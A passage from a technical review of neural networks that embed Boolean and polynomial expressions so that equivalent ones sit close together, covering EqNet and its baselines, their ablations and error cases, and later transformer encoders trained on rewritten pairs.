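| ONEV-POLY10 | 1 | 83 | 1,291 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| ONEV-POLY13 | 1 | 677 | 107,725 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 56.2 |
| POLY5 | 3 | 150 | 516 | 37.8 | 34.1 | 2.2 | 46.8 | 59.1 |
| POLY8 | 3 | 1,102 | 11,451 | 13.9 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 |

The figure of ten variables printed for BOOL10 is almost certainly a misprint. BOOL10 has 256 classes, one for each possible truth table of three variables. With ten variables, trees of only five nodes already produce 7,312 classes.

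On BOOL8 the baselines score between 10.7% and 17.2%. This is at least eight times better than chance, but on average fewer than one of an expression's five nearest neighbours is equivalent to it, even though most expressions have hundreds of equivalents. The GRU beats TF-IDF by 6.5 percentage points, but this gain may come from symbol order, which the GRU also encodes and which is still surface form. A redesigned TreeNN with an extra regulariser scored 58.1% on the same test, so much higher scores are possible. Researchers have since used these datasets for other encoders, including the one in *Semantic Representations of Mathematical Expressions in a Continuous Vector Space* (2022), which learns by generating equivalent expressions.

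The single-variable datasets resemble the one Zaremba and colleagues used, yet the one-layer TreeNN scores only 10.9% and 10.0% on them. These scores are compatible with the 95.3% from 2014 because the earlier task was to name familiar classes, while the 2017 task was to place unfamiliar expressions next to their equivalents.

### When counting symbols beats a trained network

TF-IDF gives a ⇒ b and b ⇒ a the same vector, yet it is the best of the five baselines on five of the 14 datasets. On BOOLL5, for example, it scores 31.1%, compared with 20.7% for the GRU and 0.1% for the one-layer TreeNN.

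TF-IDF does well there because the formulas are short and there are many variables. A tree with five nodes has at most three leaves, and 32,000 of the 36,050 formulas have exactly three. Two of these rarely contain the same three variables, and when they do, they may well be reorderings of each other, such as a ∧ (b ∧ c) and (c ∧ a) ∧ b. The weighting also helps, because it makes TF-IDF rely much more on which variables occur when there are ten than when there are three. With ten variables, each occurs in about 27% of the three-leaf formulas and gets a weight of log(1/0.27), or about 1.3, whereas with three, each occurs in about 70% and gets a weight of only 0.35.

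The closest comparison in Allamanis and colleagues' results suggests that adding variables hurts TF-IDF less than most of the other models. This is weaker than their conclusion that TF-IDF performs better with more variables. BOOL5 and BOOLL5 have the same operators and maximum tree size, but BOOLL5 has more variables. TF-IDF falls from 34.9% on BOOL5 to 31.1% on BOOLL5, while the GRU falls from 35.8% to 20.7%. Both TreeNNs also fall further than TF-IDF, the two-layer one from 26.0% to 0.5%. The stack-augmented RNN loses only about one point, but it starts from just 12.4%.

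The one-layer TreeNN's 0.1% is harder to interpret. The network may have learned almost nothing and scattered its vectors. But it would score just as badly if it put a ∧ (b ∧ c) next to formulas such as a ∧ (b ∧ d) and a ∧ (b ∧ e), since replacing one variable in this formula always changes its meaning. There are 21 ways to replace one of its three variables with a variable not already in it, more than enough to fill five neighbour places. That would also be a syntactic shortcut, but a different one from TF-IDF's, which is sensitive to replaced symbols and ignores their order. One would have to look at the neighbours to decide between these explanations, and Allamanis and colleagues print them only for BOOL8 and POLY8.

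They blame vanishing or exploding gradients for the TreeNNs' uneven results, but these cannot be the main cause on BOOLL5, where a three-leaf tree is only two steps deep. A shortage of examples is a more likely cause, since BOOLL5 has about five expressions per class and only about three of those go into training. However, no experiment varied the number of expressions per class while holding the rest fixed.

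Whatever the cause, none of the four networks' scores on BOOLL5 is evidence that the network captures meaning, because counting symbols does better.

### A plain network that succeeded

On SIMPBOOL10, the two-layer TreeNN scored 93.4% without any special regulariser. A two-layer TreeNN can in principle compute truth tables for formulas of three variables, and the trained network grouped unseen formulas almost as well as a network that did so would. The architecture therefore does not force grouping by form.

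The same design scored only 25.5% on SIMPBOOL8, which has the same variables and operators as SIMPBOOL10 but smaller trees. One difference is that SIMPBOOL10 caps each class at 200 expressions. Without a cap, a few common classes supply much of the training data, and a network can substantially reduce its loss by recognising those. The cap alone cannot ensure a high score, because BOOL10 has it too and the score there was 20.2%. BOOL10 adds ⊕ and ⇒, and ⊕ is harder for Combine to handle than ∧ or ∨.

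Chance may also have affected the result. Allamanis and colleagues give one number per network and dataset, without showing how much it varies between runs, and they describe the training of deep TreeNNs as unstable. A second run on SIMPBOOL8 might have given quite a different result.

### The wrong neighbours

The clearest evidence of a shortcut comes from individual mistakes. Allamanis and colleagues list six expressions from BOOL8 and POLY8 and, for each encoder, show the nearest neighbour if it was not equivalent to the original expression.

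| Expression | TF-IDF | GRU | 1-layer TreeNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ∧ (a ∧ (a ∧ ¬c)) | c ∧ ((a ∧ a) ∧ ¬a) | correct | a ∧ (a ∧ (a ∧ ¬b)) |
| a ∧ (a ∧ (c ⇒ ¬c)) | c ⇒ ¬((c ∧ a) ∧ a) | a ∧ (a ∧ (c ∧ ¬c)) | a ∧ (a ∧ (c ⇒ ¬b)) |
| (a ∧ a) ∧ (c ⇒ ¬c) | c ⇒ ¬((c ∧ a) ∧ a) | same as the expression | (a ∧ a) ∧ (c ⇒ ¬b) |
| a + (c·(a + c)) | a + (c + a)·c | b + (c·(a + c)) | a + (c·(b + c)) |
| ((a + c)·c) + a | (c·a) + (a + c) | ((b + c)·c) + a | ((b + c)·c) + a |
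| (b·b) − b | b·(b − b) | (b + b)·b − b | (a − c)·b − b |

Two entries must be misprints. The GRU's neighbour in the third row is identical to the expression. In the fourth row, TF-IDF's neighbour is equivalent to the expression under the usual order of operations, so the intended formula was probably (a + (c + a))·c.

TF-IDF's wrong neighbours contain the same symbols as the original expressions, arranged differently. In the first row, both formulas contain three a's, one c, three ∧'s and one ¬, but the neighbour is always false because it requires both a and ¬a. The second and third expressions are equivalent and contain the same symbols. TF-IDF gives them and their shared wrong neighbour the same vector, so the wrong formula came first only because of how the program broke the tie.

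The nearest neighbours in the TreeNN's representations mostly have the same tree as the original expression, with one leaf changed. All three Boolean expressions in the table simplify to a ∧ ¬c, so the other two are correct neighbours for each, but the TreeNN placed each one closest to a formula of the same shape with ¬b in place of ¬c. The fourth and fifth expressions are mirror images, and both expand to a + a·c + c·c. The TreeNN put a + (c·(a + c)) closer to a + (c·(b + c)), which has the same shape but a different meaning, than to its mirror image. In their slides, Allamanis and colleagues describe the TreeNN's representations as "mostly syntactic".

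The GRU makes similar mistakes but sometimes changes an operator. For example, it puts c ∧ ¬c, which is always false, in place of c ⇒ ¬c, which is equivalent to ¬c.

Some of these neighbours are also close in meaning. The truth tables of a ∧ ¬c and a ∧ ¬b, for example, agree on six of the eight rows. But approximate meaning does not explain how the TreeNN groups formulas. If it did, the nearest neighbours would have been equivalent formulas, which agree on all eight rows.

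Exhaustive generation makes such mistakes easy, because every look-alike is in the dataset. There are 17 ways to replace one variable or binary operator in a ∧ (a ∧ (a ∧ ¬c)), and 15 of them change its meaning. An encoder that places formulas closer together the more symbols they share in the same positions could fill all five places with wrong answers.

Six expressions are a small sample, and the researchers do not say how they chose them. They report that the GRU and the TreeNN tend to confuse expressions that differ in one or two deeply nested symbols, but they do not count how often this happens. They also do not compare the form of the wrong neighbours with the form of the equivalent expressions that the encoder missed.

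### Plots of negation and scores inside the tree

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Allamanis and colleagues used the first two directions to plot the 64-entry vectors of 13 simple Boolean expressions, such as a, a ∧ b and a ∨ (b ∧ c), and their negations. The expressions and their negations occupy different parts of the plot. In a similar plot of polynomials, b and −b differ along the vertical axis, and c and −c differ along a diagonal.

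An expression and its negation look almost the same, so their separation is evidence against a purely syntactic encoding. How strong this evidence is depends on what a PCA plot preserves. For any two vectors u and v,

‖u − v‖² = (distance in the plot)² + (distance in the other 62 dimensions)².

Points that are far apart in the plot are therefore far apart in the full space, but points that touch in the plot may not be close in the full space. The separation of negations is real, but no two expressions in the plots are equivalent, so the plots cannot show whether the encoder brings equivalent expressions together. There is also no matching plot for a baseline such as a GRU, which might separate negations just as well, since a ¬ at the front of a formula is easy to detect from form alone.

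Other plots use t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours together but distorts larger distances to do so. The equation above does not hold for t-SNE, so even a wide gap in such a plot is weak evidence that the original vectors are far apart. Allamanis and colleagues put interactive t-SNE plots online for their redesigned network, though some datasets are missing or incomplete because the computation ran out of memory. *E-Gen* (2025) uses t-SNE to reduce vectors of 512 numbers to two for 17 simple expressions and their equivalents. In a separate numerical test, *E-Gen* uses an algorithm to group 8,077 expressions by their full vectors and compares the groups with the 279 true classes.

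Allamanis and colleagues also drew the syntax trees of seven test expressions and coloured each node by the redesigned network's nearest-neighbour score for the subexpression below it. Some expressions score well at the root although parts of them score badly. This can happen because a subexpression's vector affects the root only through Combine. If b and b ∧ b have distant vectors but Combine returns nearly the same result for both, the error disappears one step up. The researchers suggest that the network gives very common expressions, such as single variables, their own locations instead of grouping them with their equivalents. A good score for whole formulas therefore does not show that the network represents the meaning of every part.

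### How far the results reach

The formulas in these tests are small. Boolean trees have at most ten nodes, and at most five in the datasets with ten variables. Formulas in actual proofs are longer and don't include every possible combination of a few symbols. Much of the output of exhaustive generation is repetitive, with formulas such as a ∧ (a ∧ (a ∧ ¬c)) that people have little reason to write. The results show that several standard networks grouped small formulas by form under these conditions, but the percentages are weak evidence about other collections of formulas.

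The networks also date from 2017, use vectors of 64 numbers, and include no transformers. Larger and newer encoders still show a related weakness on mathematical prose. In *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026) assembled 270 pairs of equivalent statements worded in the vocabularies of different fields, such as the identity map as defined in set theory and in category theory. With the best of six existing embedding models, the closest vector to a statement belonged to its partner for 25.0% of the statements; with the worst, the figure was 2.8%. The vectors clustered mostly by field. A two-dimensional plot illustrates the clustering, but the retrieval scores are the main evidence.

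For formulas, the size of the effect depends on the training. Candussio and colleagues tested their transformer on pairs chosen to look alike but differ in meaning, a test the 2017 study did not run systematically. The transformer's average similarity was 0.308 for these pairs and 0.966 for equivalent ones. Form may still have a small influence. Similarity computed from how the formulas evaluate was 0.225 for the look-alike pairs, so the transformer's figure was 0.083 too high, compared with 0.012 for random non-equivalent pairs.

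## Ablation experiments: equivalence-class training and the subexpression autoencoder

Allamanis and colleagues built the neural equivalence network, or EqNet, to overcome the failures of standard TreeNNs. EqNet is a TreeNN with a new Combine function and a regulariser called the subexpression autoencoder. They ran ablations to find out what each change contributed, removing a part and measuring how much the scores fell. The results also bear on why the standard networks grouped formulas by form.

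### The combining function

EqNet computes the vector of a node n from the vectors of its children c₀, …, cₖ as follows:

z = [r(c₀), …, r(cₖ)]
h = σ(W₁ z)
v = W₂ z + W₃ h
r(n) = v / ‖v‖

The list z is the children's vectors joined end to end, so for a binary operator it has 128 numbers, 64 from each child. The matrix W₁ reduces z to eight numbers, and σ squashes each of them to give the hidden layer h. Allamanis and colleagues do not define σ, but the symbol usually stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The term W₂z is a residual path, which carries the children's vectors to the parent without passing them through σ. Dividing by ‖v‖ gives the result length 1, the same length as the variables' vectors. Each operator has its own three matrices.

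The hidden layer lets Combine handle ⊕. Without it, v would be a sum of one contribution from each child, and Combine could not handle ⊕, just as a single-layer TreeNN cannot. Rescaling the sum would not help, because it leaves the direction of v unchanged.

Eight hidden numbers are enough for formulas of three variables. Write true as 1 and false as −1, and let s be 1 when x and y are both true and 0 otherwise. Then

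x ⊕ y = 1 + x + y − 4s.

A hidden number with large weights can supply s almost exactly, the residual path supplies x + y, and an entry that is the same in every vector supplies the 1. The network needs one hidden number for each of the eight rows of the truth table. The two-layer TreeNN baseline has 16 hidden numbers and no residual path. It needs two per row for ⊕, so it also has just enough. Good weights therefore exist for both networks on Boolean formulas of three variables, and a difference in their scores there reflects which weights training produced.

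Allamanis and colleagues tried more layers at each node and saw no improvement. They call rescaling the vectors to length 1 vital and write that all their multi-layer TreeNNs ended up with poor weights without it. That claim is too strong, because the two-layer baseline doesn't rescale its vectors and still scored 93.4% on SIMPBOOL10.

### Training on whole classes

EqNet learns to name the equivalence class of each training expression. Every class eⱼ in the training set has its own learned vector qⱼ and a learned number bⱼ. If r is the embedding of an expression T, the probability that T belongs to class eᵢ is

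P(eᵢ | T) = exp(r · qᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(r · qⱼ + bⱼ).

The usual next step would be to maximise the probability of the correct class, but vectors of length 1 make that difficult. BOOL8 has about 186 training classes. If every qⱼ also had length 1 and every bⱼ were zero, the products r · qⱼ would lie between −1 and 1, and the probability of the correct class could never exceed about 4%. Longer class vectors raise this limit, but training would first have to lengthen them.

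Allamanis and colleagues therefore use a max-margin loss, which depends only on how far the correct class is ahead of its closest rival:

loss = max(0, max over j ≠ i of log P(eⱼ | T) − log P(eᵢ | T) + m).

The printed formula has "arg max" in place of the inner "max". This must be a typo, because an arg max would return a class, not a number. The two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, so the loss compares only the scores sⱼ = r · qⱼ + bⱼ. The margin m is 0.5. If the correct class scores 2.0 and the highest-scoring wrong class scores 1.8, the loss is 0.3. If that wrong class scores 1.4 instead, the loss is zero.

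Under the max-margin loss, an expression contributes nothing more to training once the correct class leads by the margin. An expression that the network already classifies by its symbols therefore gives no signal for learning meaning, whereas under cross-entropy it still gives a weak one.

The class vectors are not used after training. The tests compare only the embeddings, so they can include classes absent from training.

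Labelling whole classes uses the fact that equivalence is transitive. If ten expressions share a class, all ten have the same target qᵢ, and the network doesn't have to infer from separate pairs that they belong together. Allamanis and colleagues also tried training on pairs, with what they call a Siamese objective. One network encodes both expressions, and the loss is lower when similar expressions are close together and dissimilar ones are far apart. They found the optimisation "very unstable" and the results worse, but give no figures. They suspect, but did not test, that the repeated use of Combine makes training unstable and that equivalence is harder to learn than similarity because it is a stronger property. Learning from pairs can work, since *E-Gen* reports 97.6% clustering accuracy for a transformer with a contrastive loss, though its data and loss also differ from those in the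 2017 paper.

### The subexpression autoencoder

The class loss is zero whenever each expression's vector falls in the region where its class outscores every other class by the margin, so equivalent expressions can still have vectors that are far apart. For example, EqNet could put a ⇒ b at one end of that region and ¬a ∨ b at the other. It would then do worse on larger formulas, because Combine would have to learn separately how to handle a child at each location.

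The subexpression autoencoder is meant to prevent this. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer called the bottleneck. A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged copy of the input and learns to reproduce the original.

Take a node F = F₁ ∨ F₂, with vectors r, r₁ and r₂. In training, EqNet does the following at this node:

1. It joins r, r₁ and r₂ into a list of 192 numbers.
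2. It sets a random 61% of them to zero, which leaves about 75.
3. An encoder with its own weights for ∨ reduces the list to eight numbers.
4. A decoder expands the eight numbers to 128, which are guesses r̃₁ and r̃₂ for the two children, and scales them so that together they have the same length as the original pair.
5. Combine, with its usual weights for ∨, computes a parent r̃ from the two guesses.
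6. The extra loss is −(r̃₁ · r₁ + r̃₂ · r₂ + r̃ · r).

This extra loss reaches its minimum of −3 when all three reconstructions are perfect. EqNet averages it over all non-leaf nodes of the tree, multiplies the average by a weight μ and adds the result to the class loss. The eight numbers are not used to compute embeddings, so a trained EqNet does not need the encoder or the decoder.

Recomputing the parent puts extra weight on mistakes that affect the parent's meaning. If F₂ is always true, so is F, and a wrong guess for r₁ need not change r̃. If F₂ is always false, F has the same meaning as F₁, and EqNet is penalized twice for the same wrong guess, once for the child and once for the parent.

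### Why reconstruction might favour meaning

In the slides for their 2017 talk, Allamanis and colleagues link the bottleneck to "abstraction" and the noise to "reversibility". Eight numbers leave little room for detail, so the network has to summarise. Because the noise removes much of each child's vector, the network must reconstruct the missing part from the parent and the sibling. The researchers compare this to unification in logic programming, a matching procedure that passes information both up and down a formula.

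When F = F₁ ∨ F₂, the values of F and F₂ partly determine F₁. F₁ must be false where F is false, and true where F is true and F₂ is false. It is undetermined only where F₂ is true. When F = F₁ ⊕ F₂, the values of F and F₂ determine F₁ completely, because F₁ always equals F ⊕ F₂.

Allamanis and colleagues also argue that the regulariser merges equivalent expressions. Suppose G is equivalent to F₁ but has a distant vector, and Combine still gives F₁ ∨ F₂ and G ∨ F₂ nearly the same vector. The noise will sometimes erase the entries in which the two inputs differ. The decoder then receives the same input and returns the same guess in both cases. Because the loss is lower when the guess is closer to the child, training pulls the vectors of F₁ and G toward that guess, and over time toward each other.

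Noise alone is not enough for this argument to hold. If F₁ and G differ in five entries, the chance that the noise erases all five differences is 0.61⁵, or about 8%. For ten entries it is 0.7%. Two distant vectors with 64 entries are likely to differ in most of them, so the noise would almost never erase every difference. The bottleneck would have to discard the differences that survive.

Whether it discards wording or meaning is an open question. The reasoning assumes that a child's meaning is easier to predict from its relatives than its wording is, which nobody has proved. Wording is also predictable, because the text of F₁ ∨ F₂ contains the whole text of F₁. If an encoder stored only surface form, the parent's vector could still help to reconstruct the child's.

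Compression is a better reason to expect meaning to survive. Based on the counts that Allamanis and colleagues give, picking out one formula in BOOL8 takes 18.0 bits, of which 6.2 identify its class and 11.8 identify its wording within the class. A network with limited capacity can save many bits by dropping the wording. In BOOLL5 the class takes 11.8 bits and the wording only 3.3, so dropping the wording saves much less. If the regulariser works because of compression, it should help more on BOOL8 than on BOOLL5.

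The regulariser can also merge expressions that are not equivalent, because it doesn't use class labels. Both a ∨ True and b ∨ True are always true, so each gives the autoencoder the same parent and the same sibling. The merging argument therefore applies to a and b as it does to F₁ and G. Only the class loss, and other formulas in which a and b lead to different parents, keep the representations of the two variables distinct.

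An even simpler way to satisfy the regulariser would be to give every expression the same vector, since there would then be nothing left to predict. This probably explains why Allamanis and colleagues found it counterproductive early in training. Before the class loss has pulled different meanings apart, a reward for predictability mostly pulls everything together. They therefore let the weight rise with the number t of epochs, or passes through the training data:

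μ = 1 − 10^(−νt).

With the reported value of ν = 4, the weight is 0 at t = 0 and 0.9999 at t = 1. If t counts whole epochs, the formula effectively turns the regulariser on after the first epoch rather than increasing its weight gradually, as its form suggests. With ν = 0.1, the weight would be 0.21 after one epoch and 0.90 after ten.

### Scores

The table shows EqNet's scores on held-out classes, again with k = 5, beside the best of the five baselines on each dataset.

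| Dataset | EqNet (%) | Best baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPBOOL8 | 97.4 | 30.9 (GRU) |
| SIMPBOOL10 | 99.1 | 93.4 (2-layer TreeNN) |
| BOOL5 | 65.8 | 35.8 (GRU) |
| BOOL8 | 58.1 | 17.2 (GRU) |
| BOOL10 | 71.4 | 20.2 (2-layer TreeNN) |
| SIMPBOOLL5 | 85.0 | 53.1 (TF-IDF) |
| BOOLL5 | 75.2 | 31.1 (TF-IDF) |
| SIMPPOLY5 | 65.6 | 40.6 (1-layer TreeNN) |
| SIMPPOLY8 | 98.9 | 36.1 (TF-IDF) |
| SIMPPOLY10 | 99.3 | 25.9 (TF-IDF) |
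| ONEV-POLY10 | 81.3 | 43.5 (TF-IDF) |
| ONEV-POLY13 | 90.4 | 56.2 (2-layer TreeNN) |
| POLY5 | 55.3 | 59.1 (2-layer TreeNN) |
| POLY8 | 86.2 | 14.8 (2-layer TreeNN) |

EqNet wins on 13 of the 14 datasets, usually by a wide margin. The exception is POLY5, where the two-layer TreeNN is 3.8 points ahead. Allamanis and colleagues suggest the dataset's small size may be responsible. It has 516 expressions in 150 classes, so at most 30 classes were held out, and a gap of this size is weak evidence that the TreeNN is better.

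On BOOLL5, both baseline TreeNNs scored below 1%, while EqNet reached 75.2% with the same data. A shortage of data may have hurt the other networks, but it does not by itself prevent a TreeNN from learning to group these formulas.

EqNet does about as well on unseen equivalence classes as on those it was trained on, as Allamanis and colleagues point out in their slides. It has therefore not merely memorised what the members of each class look like.

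To test whether EqNet had learned rules that carry over to other formulas, the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, in 11 combinations. For example, they trained it on BOOL5 and had it group the larger formulas of BOOL8. Its average score was only slightly lower than in the ordinary tests. Most combinations go from small formulas to larger ones, but for the pair POLY8 and SIMPPOLY8, the maximum tree size is the same and the test set has fewer operators, so the average does not measure only transfer to larger formulas.

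### Errors with ⊕ and ⇒

EqNet scores 97.4% on SIMPBOOL8 but 58.1% on BOOL8, which adds the operators ⊕ and ⇒. Allamanis and colleagues inspected its mistakes by hand and found that confusions were more common when a formula contained one of these operators. In BOOL5, and among the top 100 expressions in BOOL10, they found no mistakes in formulas without ⊕ or ⇒.

Part of this pattern is expected. Based on the dataset sizes, about 85% of the formulas in BOOL8 contain ⊕ or ⇒, so most mistakes there would involve these operators even if they were no harder than the others. In BOOL5, however, 411 of the 1,239 formulas contain neither operator, and it is unlikely to be chance that none of the mistakes came from this third.

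The reason is less clear. EqNet's Combine can represent ⊕, and even a single layer can represent ⇒. The reasoning behind the regulariser doesn't explain the pattern either, since ⊕ is the operator for which one can always recover a child from its parent and sibling. The cause may be that more operators allow more ways to write the same thing. A class in BOOL8 averages 1,111 expressions, compared with 325 in SIMPBOOL8. Datasets that add only ⊕ or only ⇒ would help to decide between these explanations.

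Allamanis and colleagues list nearest neighbours for six expressions, and EqNet gets four right. For (a ∧ a) ∧ (c ⇒ ¬c), it wrongly gives (¬(b ⇒ (b ∨ c))) ∧ a. The two formulas look quite different, but their truth tables agree on six of eight rows, because the second is always false and the first is true only when a is true and c is false. For (b·b) − b, it gives (b·b)·b − b, which has one more factor and the same value only when b is 0 or 1. The researchers conclude that the expressions EqNet confuses tend to be more varied in form and closer in meaning than those the GRU and the TreeNN confuse. The Boolean example fits this description, but the polynomial one looks like the kind of mistake the baselines made.

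### Removing the parts

For the ablations, Allamanis and colleagues plot the nearest-neighbour score against the number of neighbours k, from 1 to 15, and measure the area under the curve. Without the subexpression autoencoder, the area is 16.8% smaller on seen classes and 19.7% smaller on unseen ones. When the network is trained on one dataset and tested on another, the area is 8.8% smaller. The two-layer TreeNN, which has no autoencoder, no residual path and no rescaling to length 1, has a 60.9% smaller area than EqNet.

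Averaged over the 14 datasets, EqNet scores 80.6% with k = 5 and the two-layer TreeNN scores 27.6%, a gap of 53 points. If removing the autoencoder also lowers this average by a relative 19.7%, EqNet would still score about 65% without it. The autoencoder would then account for roughly 16 of the 53 points, and the residual path, the rescaling and the other differences would account for the remaining 37.

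Neither the residual path nor the rescaling significantly improved a two-layer TreeNN on its own. An earlier draft by Allamanis and colleagues had credited the rescaling alone.

The residual path and the rescaling may depend on each other because of the initial weights. Training starts with small random weights, so W₁z is close to zero for every z. If σ is the logistic function, every hidden number is then close to 0.5, whatever the children are. Without a residual path, v is therefore almost constant, and rescaling leaves it almost constant. With a residual path, v depends on the children from the start, but small weights shrink it at every node on the way up the tree, and rescaling undoes the shrinking. This explanation came after the finding and depends on what σ is, but it fits the finding.

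The ablation fairly tests whether the autoencoder helps, but it gives only weak evidence of why. Allamanis and colleagues compared it with using no regulariser, and many regularisers improve a network's performance on unfamiliar data. A penalty on large weights or noise added to the children's vectors might have worked as well without any connection to meaning. The percentages are also identical in the draft and the published paper, so the case they presented in 2017 for abstraction and reversibility did not include a new experiment on the autoencoder.

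Even with the autoencoder, EqNet seems to have kept some common subexpressions apart from their equivalents, which counts against the merging argument in particular. If the regulariser worked mainly by drawing distant equivalents together, it should succeed with the expressions that occur most often. Measuring the distances between equivalent subexpressions with and without the autoencoder would test this directly.

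Allamanis and colleagues write that the regulariser helped more on large and diverse datasets in the transfer tests. This is compatible with the idea that it saves room by dropping wording, but they give averages and no figures for individual datasets, so one can't check whether BOOL8 gained more than BOOLL5. *Semantic Representations of Mathematical Expressions in a Continuous Vector Space* reports that Liu later extended the design with a dropout layer and a stacked version of the autoencoder.

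### Poor optimisation or a preference for form

The baselines may have failed for a less interesting reason than a preference for form. Perhaps training never found good weights for them.

Much of the evidence supports this. On three-variable Boolean formulas, the two-layer TreeNN can represent the solution as well as EqNet, yet it does far worse on BOOL8. Most of EqNet's improvement seems to come from the residual path and the rescaling, which Allamanis and colleagues introduced to make the network more flexible and its training more stable. Neither change penalises reliance on surface form. The two-layer TreeNN also scores very differently on SIMPBOOL8 and SIMPBOOL10, as one would expect if success depended on whether training happened to go well.

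The settings that Allamanis and colleagues list for the two-layer TreeNN also support this. Its initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.0001, compared with about 0.009 for EqNet. With weights that small, a change in a child's vector shrinks by a factor of more than a million before it reaches the parent's vector. At the start of training, the variables in a formula therefore have practically no effect on its embedding, even in a tree only two steps deep like those in BOOLL5. The TreeNN of Zaremba and colleagues had depended on its initial weights for the same reason. The small weights make learning harder but not impossible, because RMSprop, the optimiser in these experiments, enlarges small gradients. They were also the best setting that an automatic search found on the tuning dataset.

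Poor optimisation cannot be the whole explanation. The GRU has gates designed to keep gradients from vanishing, yet it made similar mistakes and did only slightly better than the TreeNNs on BOOL8. The GRU may have had its own training problems, though. It may even have used a different loss, since its listed settings, unlike those of the TreeNNs, include no margin.

We can't tell from the look-alike neighbours whether the TreeNN settled on a shortcut or stopped training too early, since either could produce the same wrong neighbours. A badly trained TreeNN would not make random mistakes, because Combine is continuous and can give nearly the same vector to formulas that differ in one deep leaf before it has learned anything. In that case, the network starts out grouping formulas by form, and training has to move it away from this.

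Each baseline's training loss would help distinguish a network that relies on a shortcut from one that failed to train. The first should have a low loss, because its shortcut works on the training data, while the second should have a high loss and do badly even on expressions it has seen. Allamanis and colleagues do not report training losses. They also give only one score per network and dataset, so an unlucky initialization could explain any single baseline result.

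A residual path and a fixed vector length change how easily training reaches a solution. The ablations also leave unclear whether they change which of several solutions it reaches first, and training losses alone would not settle this. If EqNet and a baseline both fitted the training data perfectly and only EqNet grouped unseen formulas by meaning, the architecture would have affected which solution training reached, not just whether training succeeded. One could test this by giving the two-layer TreeNN the initial weights of Zaremba and colleagues, training it repeatedly until its loss matched EqNet's, and comparing the two networks' neighbours. Allamanis and colleagues published the code and datasets needed for this experiment.

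## Experiments with rewritten pairs: generation, contrastive losses and data augmentation

EqNet can only be trained on expressions whose equivalence class is known. Sorting large formulas into classes takes a lot of computation, but a program can easily produce a pair of equivalent expressions with different surface forms by applying a valid rule to a formula, such as swapping the operands of ∧. Allamanis and colleagues had found training on pairs unstable. Researchers who later trained transformers on pairs got much better results, though these depend heavily on which rewrites the pairs contain.

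### Writing the other version

In *Semantic Representations of Mathematical Expressions in a Continuous Vector Space*, Gangwar and Kani trained a transformer called SemEmb to generate an equivalent of a given expression, such as tan(x) for sin(x)/cos(x). Its encoder turns the input expression into token vectors, which its decoder uses to generate the output one token at a time. After training, Gangwar and Kani kept only the encoder and pooled its token vectors into one embedding by taking the largest value of each entry across tokens.

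A short calculation shows why this task could remove surface detail. Suppose a class has m members and training uses every ordered pair of different members equally often. The loss is lowest when the network gives each of the other m − 1 members the probability 1/(m − 1). For two inputs x and x′ from the same class, the ideal predictions differ only in that each leaves out its own input, so they share

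(m − 2)/(m − 1)

of their probability. With m = 102 the overlap is 99%, and the encoder gains almost nothing by recording which of the 102 forms it read. With m = 2 there is no overlap. The network must write x′ for x and x for x′, so the encoder has to preserve the form.

Large classes therefore make surface detail unnecessary but don't guarantee that it disappears. The decoder has access to all the token vectors and could learn to ignore the differences between equivalent inputs. Gangwar and Kani's loss also contains no term for the distance between embeddings.

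For comparison, they trained the same network as an autoencoder, called StructEmb, which reproduces its input exactly and must retain the complete surface form to do this. The next table gives both networks' nearest-neighbour scores on the held-out classes of the 2017 datasets, with k = 5 and 64-dimensional embeddings. It also includes EqNet-L, Liu's 2022 extension of EqNet, where scores are available. The second column is the number of training pairs divided by the number of training expressions.

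| Dataset | Pairs per expression | StructEmb (%) | SemEmb (%) | EqNet-L (%) | SemEmb's lead over EqNet (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPPOLY10 | 216 | 40.1 | 99.8 | – | +0.5 |
| SIMPBOOL8 | 206 | 36.9 | 99.4 | – | +2.0 |
| ONEV-POLY13 | 166 | 38.7 | 99.6 | – | +9.2 |
| BOOL10 | 119 | 10.8 | 91.3 | – | +19.9 |
| SIMPBOOL10 | 111 | 24.4 | 95.5 | – | −3.6 |
| BOOL8 | 110 | 30.6 | 100.0 | – | +41.9 |
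| SIMPPOLY8 | 59 | 47.6 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 0.0 |
| POLY8 | 38 | 32.7 | 87.3 | 87.1 | +1.1 |
| ONEV-POLY10 | 33 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 80.0 | −7.2 |
| BOOL5 | 25 | 36.4 | 57.7 | 73.7 | −8.1 |
| BOOLL5 | 24 | 38.3 | 36.0 | – | −39.2 |
| SIMPBOOLL5 | 11 | 55.1 | 71.1 | 72.1 | −13.9 |
| SIMPPOLY5 | 6 | 28.1 | 20.8 | 56.3 | −44.8 |
| POLY5 | 4 | 5.7 | 45.2 | – | −10.1 |

On BOOL8, changing the output the network is trained to produce raises the score from 30.6% to 100%. The architecture and the training expressions are the same, so this is strong evidence that the objective matters. StructEmb, which scored 30.6%, was trained without information about equivalence but still beat the best 2017 baseline on that dataset by 13.4 points.

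Gangwar and Kani conclude that SemEmb beats earlier methods when it has enough training examples. SemEmb's scores track the number of rewrites per expression more closely than the total number of pairs. It scores 98.9% on SIMPPOLY8, which has 113,660 pairs, but only 36.0% on BOOLL5, which has 552,642 pairs, and there it falls slightly below StructEmb. On the eight datasets with at least 38 pairs per expression, SemEmb scores 87% or more. On the other six, it scores below 75% and always below EqNet. One would expect this pattern if small classes encourage the encoder to preserve form, but these datasets also differ in other ways, including the number of variables.

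Liu's changes to EqNet had mixed results. EqNet-L beats EqNet on two of the six datasets for which the table gives its score, POLY8 and BOOL5, and scores lower on the other four. SemEmb scores slightly higher than EqNet-L on two of the six and lower on four.

SemEmb also does poorly on formulas larger than those in its training set. After training on BOOL5, it scores 32.5% on BOOL8 and 12.5% on BOOL10. It averages 43.7% over the 11 dataset combinations that Gangwar and Kani tried, whereas EqNet's average fell only slightly in the corresponding test. But SemEmb scores 98.9% when going from POLY8 to SIMPPOLY8, the only combination in which the maximum tree size stays the same, so the problem is probably length. A transformer trained on formulas of at most five symbols has not been trained on a symbol in the eighth position, while a TreeNN applies the same Combine function at every depth.

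### Nearest neighbours when equivalents are scarce

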